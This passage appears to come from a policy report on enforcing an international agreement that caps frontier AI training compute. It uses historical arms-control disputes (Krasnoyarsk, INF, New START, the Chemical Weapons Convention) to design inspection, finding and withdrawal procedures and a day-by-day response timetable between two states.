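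The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, is more confident about its own scenario of a joint American and Chinese pause. It puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that the project would not be worth starting. A reader replied that China would gain even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. That gives China a reason to sign, but not to cheat, since it would get the same slowdown by complying, without the risk of ending it. The reply is stronger later in the pause. If China has used the pause to catch up, it has less to lose from the agreement's collapse, and L is smaller than at signing.

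According to War on the Rocks, an agreement is most plausible while neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. That uncertainty keeps G, the gain from cheating, small enough that a realistic chance of detection can deter it. If State B became convinced that one secret training run would put it permanently ahead, State A could double its inspections and still fail to deter it.

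## How to respond to a suspected breach

Better monitoring would also achieve little if State B expected State A to do nothing after catching it cheating. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms-control agency, raised this problem in his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?", when governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his answer that a state will cheat even if detection is likely, as long as it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

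Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a study for RAND, considered four kinds of reaction: protests from world opinion, political measures by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought sanctions would influence cautious governments more than adventurous ones and would be hard to keep up.

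Restoring the military balance is also a weak threat. A state that cheats comes out ahead if it escapes detection, and if caught it ends up roughly where it would have been with no agreement. If State B thinks it would do about as well without the agreement, its loss L is close to zero, and the chance of detection and response needed to deter it, G/(G + L), is close to 100%. Iklé concluded that the injured state must show in advance that it would spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. This response would hurt the injured state too, so a violator may doubt that it would happen.

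A government that discovers a breach has reasons to call the evidence unclear. Confirming the breach commits it to expensive action, may end an agreement that still restrains its rival in other ways, and may reveal how its spies work. Declassified documents show that American leaders sometimes obscured nuclear violations they thought irreversible because they feared other states would follow.

Governments have even less reason to act on a breach that doesn't threaten them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Such governments find it easier to dispute American evidence than to join in penalties. The United States made its evidence easier to dispute in the 1980s, when it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxic "yellow rain" in Asia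 but failed to convince its own allies.

Sometimes both parties prefer to overlook a suspected breach. The START treaty of 1991 did not allow Russia to add warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested what was essentially its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads, and declared it a new type. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019), this let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States chose not to object, and the two sides agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the new missile's container so that inspectors could tell it from the old one. The arrangement kept the treaty working, but it showed that a large breach could go unpenalized.

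### Who decides at each step

A fixed procedure makes it harder to avoid a decision. The state that suspects a breach first asks the other state about it privately, so that the other state can explain itself if it is innocent or correct the problem without public embarrassment if it is not. The question needs a deadline, because otherwise the exchange can go on for years. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the next steps are an inspection or a retest, a published finding, and then a response that the parties chose before anyone was under suspicion.

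Any state can question another about a suspected breach without needing permission. An inspection requires the host to let inspectors in, and some agreements also let a council cancel it. A finding that a state broke the agreement is harder still to get, because many agreements give nobody the authority to make one. As Podvig and Woolf explain, the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow set up joint commissions to discuss complaints, but each side judged the other's compliance for itself. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a right to consultation.

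Under the large multilateral treaties, an international body can report a breach, but serious penalties usually depend on the UN Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can veto them. The snapback procedure for Iran avoided this by making the penalty automatic unless the Council voted to stop it.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences. It required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large inland radar could help guide interceptors defending the whole country. In July 1983, American intelligence found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing northeast across Soviet territory. Its two main buildings were each about 150 metres long.

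Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, trace the dispute that followed. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's joint commission within months and published its accusation in January 1984. Soviet officials replied that the radar would track satellites, which the treaty allowed. In 1987 they let three members of Congress visit the radar. The visitors found it poorly suited to tracking satellites, but also to guiding interceptors.

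Soviet leaders offered to stop work on the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States stopped building radars in Greenland and Britain, then to remove the equipment, then to turn the site into an international space centre. Washington insisted on demolition. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989, six years and two months after the radar was discovered, and his foreign minister admitted a "clear violation" the next month. In early 1993, five of the taller building's 19 storeys were still standing.

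Both sides could see where the radar was, so they argued only about its purpose. The outcome changed because Gorbachev wanted better relations and new arms agreements, and because the United States told Moscow that it would be "impossible to conclude any future agreements" on strategic weapons until it corrected the violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. Washington did not apply this condition consistently. In March 1987 President Ronald Reagan called compliance a prerequisite for future agreements, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty.

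The Soviet decision to build the radar strongly supports Iklé's argument. Former Soviet officials say the government knew the site would break the treaty. Building at Norilsk, a legal site in the far north, would have cost much more because of the permafrost. The government expected the United States to find the radar quickly and treat it as a minor technical violation, so the near certainty of detection did not deter it.

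Koch and colleagues, whose institute is sceptical of arms control, recommend that governments decide in advance which breaches are likely and how they would respond. When the ABM Treaty was signed, an illegal radar seemed very unlikely because it would be easy to detect, and the United States never adopted a response designed for one. The dispute over the illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was the only one of their four cases that ended peacefully in compliance. They chose cases that involved cheating, so this count is weak evidence of how often disputes succeed in general.

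The United States also had time for six years of argument. Podvig and Woolf consider the radar unsuitable for guiding interceptors, although some American defence officials disagreed. If a secret AI model gave State B a lasting advantage within eight months, State A would have no time for a dispute of that length.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's ban started at a range of 500 kilometres and applied only to missiles launched from land. Its inspections ended in 2001. The United States later concluded that Russia had tested a cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher on land. The treaty allowed the first kind of test for a missile intended for ships or aircraft, so each test could look legal on its own. If both tests used the same missile, Russia had broken the treaty, but Russia denied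 that the missile was the same.

American officials raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. The treaty's joint commission did not meet to discuss it until late 2016. The United States did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017 or publicly describe the violation until November 2018. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. The dispute had lasted about six years, nearly as long as the one over Krasnoyarsk.

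Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical. It shared the evidence with some NATO allies but did not release it to Russia or the public. The two governments therefore never had an agreed set of facts, and their technical experts had little to discuss. Russia made accusations of its own, including that American land-based missile-defence launchers could also fire cruise missiles.

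Earlier disclosure would probably not have saved the treaty. Russia had already expressed reservations about it, the Obama administration wanted an admission of guilt that Russia would not give, and the Trump administration was less interested in preserving it. But a precise charge would have made Russia's denials harder to sustain. When State A queries State B, it should therefore name the site, model or test and specify what evidence would settle the question. State A could also seal its own evidence in the registry on the same day. If it disclosed the evidence later, State B could not claim that State A had invented it in the meantime.

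### New START, suspended and expired

Russia breached New START openly, so nobody had to detect it. Both sides had stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. The United States formally reported non-compliance in January 2023. The next month President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, although Russia promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that Putin accused the United States of breaking the treaty.

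Washington called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications from Russia. Iklé had expected this kind of matching response to be weak, and it did not bring the inspectors back. The dispute lasted three and a half years, until the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend the treaty mainly to the war and to American concern about China's growing nuclear arsenal.

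Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, treats the episode as evidence of "America's inability to compel" Russia to comply. She is right about this, since nothing the United States did about New START changed Russian policy. But that does not show the treaty was useless. After 2022 the United States could still count Russian missiles by satellite, but its inspectors could no longer check how many warheads each one carried. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* warned that, without the limits and the exchange of data, each country could load hundreds more warheads and would plan for the worst.

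### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger procedure on paper. A member that suspects another of a breach can demand a challenge inspection of any site on that country's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so one powerful ally of the host cannot block it. Yet no member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in April 1997.

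The most obvious occasion to request a challenge inspection was in Syria. On 7 April 2018, a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder onto an apartment building in Douma, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). The paper calls such a request "uncharted territory". The OPCW already had a separate mission investigating attacks in Syria, so governments could pursue the case without making the convention's first request for a challenge inspection.

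No state has ever faced a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that these inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. That fits Syria, which Russia protected by vetoing Security Council action, but it doesn't explain why states without such a patron haven't been inspected either. The United States, for example, accused Iran of violations for years without requesting an inspection. Requesting one has risks for the accuser, which has to reveal what it knows. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared, and it may also demand an inspection in return.

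Patrons have more influence over what happens after inspectors find a breach. In April 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. No state could veto the decision, but it came four years after some of the attacks that prompted it, and Syria still did not correct its declaration. Inspectors got the access they needed only after Assad fell, ten years into the dispute over that declaration.

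### Alarms instead of accusations

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no one has to make an accusation. They do not specify how sensitive the trigger should be or estimate how often it would raise false alarms, although the plan's value depends on both.

Suppose State A receives a weekly power reading from each of 200 data centres in State B, or 10,400 readings a year. A heatwave, a product launch or a broken meter could make a reading look suspicious when there was no breach. If 1% of readings from compliant sites set off an alarm, inspectors would make about 104 needless visits a year. Even if the alarm also caught one real breach, fewer than one visit in a hundred would find a breach. Each needless visit would cost money and might expose a compliant site's secrets. After a year of this, neither government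 would take an alarm very seriously.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more breaches. If innocent readings follow a bell curve and a hidden training run raises the reading by three standard deviations, the threshold that produces 104 false alarms a year would detect the run in a given week 75% of the time. Raising the threshold until the parties expected only two false alarms a year would reduce that to 29%. The higher threshold would still catch a four-week run about 75% of the time, provided the errors in different weeks were independent.

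An automatic alarm could therefore detect a long run in a monitored building. But State B would know the threshold and could keep every reading below it by dividing the work among several sites. The alarm would also not detect a run in an undeclared hall without a meter. A patron that intended to protect State B from punishment could do so just as easily after an automatic inspection.

The proposal's main advantage is that governments would argue about the threshold before either was under suspicion. States A and B could keep this advantage and avoid most of the needless visits if they responded to an alarm with a question before any inspection. If State B's maintenance and customer records explained nine out of ten false alarms, the looser threshold would lead to about ten needless visits a year. Choosing inspections by lot would also avoid the need for one state to accuse the other.

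### How a state may suspend the agreement or leave it

Under the general law of treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. But if nobody has authority to decide whether a serious breach has occurred, either party can claim this right. New START had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, so Russia and the United States disagreed about whether Russia's suspension was lawful.

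States A and B should specify what a suspension covers. The injured state could suspend the limit on its own armed forces after a finding of breach, but only until the violator corrected it. Declarations and inspections would continue, as they would if technology cooperation were suspended.

Withdrawal clauses usually require notice. The INF Treaty required six months, New START three, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. Most also require the departing state to explain which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, but let it judge those events for itself. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that detection exposed North Korea's violations and gave other states grounds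 to respond, but could not by itself prevent the withdrawal.

Finke examines how an agreement that caps training compute should end. None of the earlier treaties in the paper specifies conditions that would show it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

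Finke would also let a state withdraw with four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. The clause is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. Members would then have time to respond before it finished building. Finke would leave out the clause if no outside country could catch up.

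Four months' notice would give less protection against a member that had already cheated. Suppose State B needs eight months to complete its secret model and gives notice of withdrawal after six. It would have the model two months before its obligations ended. State A could still respond in time if it began preparing as soon as it received the notice, so notice should immediately end all technology cooperation and free State A to prepare. Notice should not cancel any query or inspection already under way.

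A fixed term has a similar weakness. Finke warns that developers might spend the last months preparing for a surge. A violator can also wait for the agreement to expire. New START expired with its inspections still suspended. States A and B could agree that if a case is open on the last day, the relevant limits and inspections continue until it closes, for up to a year.

### A response timetable for States A and B

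Suppose each state must announce any computing site that uses more than 10 megawatts, and State A's satellites find an unannounced building in State B that seems to use 20. State A suspects a secret training run.

| Day | What happens | Who decides | If State B refuses or the states disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | State A sends a private query that names the building, and seals its evidence in the registry | State A | State B cannot block a query |
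| 14 | State B's explanation and power records are due | State B | Silence leads directly to an inspection |
| 17 | Inspectors enter under managed access | State A demands it; only both states together can cancel it | After 48 hours, refusal counts as a breach of the access rule |
| 24 | Inspectors send their measurements to both governments at the same time | The inspectors | State B can add a reply but cannot delay the report |
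| 28 | The registry publishes a finding | The secretariat, if the measurements meet the agreed standard; otherwise the joint commission | The registry shows a deadlock as "not agreed" |
| 30 | State B loses its rented chips | Nobody; the penalty is automatic | Only both states together can stop it |
| 60 | If State B has not corrected a serious breach, State A may suspend the 10% limit for its own armed forces | State A | State B can end the suspension by correcting the breach |
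| 90 | State A may give four months' notice of withdrawal | State A | Inspections continue during the notice period |

The finding requires inspectors to establish only that State B broke the announcement rule. If the machines turn out to run an online shop, State B can declare the site and get its rented chips back, and the case ends. If inspectors find an undeclared run above 10^26 operations in the logs, the breach is serious and the later penalties apply. State B might refuse access only to protect other secrets, but refusal has to be penalized as heavily as a breach, or a guilty state would always refuse.

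If State A suspected a military model rather than a building, the assessors would retest the model instead of making the visit. The 200 attempts would take 40 hours with 50 running at once, so the assessors could finish within the same week.

The procedure uses up part of State A's response window. If State A waited a month for a finding before it started preparing, it would have five months to detect the breach instead of six, and in the earlier example five months was too short to deter State B. State A should therefore be free to start preparing on day 0, for instance by reserving chips and strengthening its networks, as long as it doesn't exceed any limit. Its response takes two months to prepare, so it would be ready on about day 60.

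No third country votes under this timetable, so an ally of State B could not veto the penalty. But the ally could still rent State B 20,000 of its own chips on day 31. To prevent this, State A would need the main chip-owning countries to promise, before any dispute began, not to replace chips a violator had lost.
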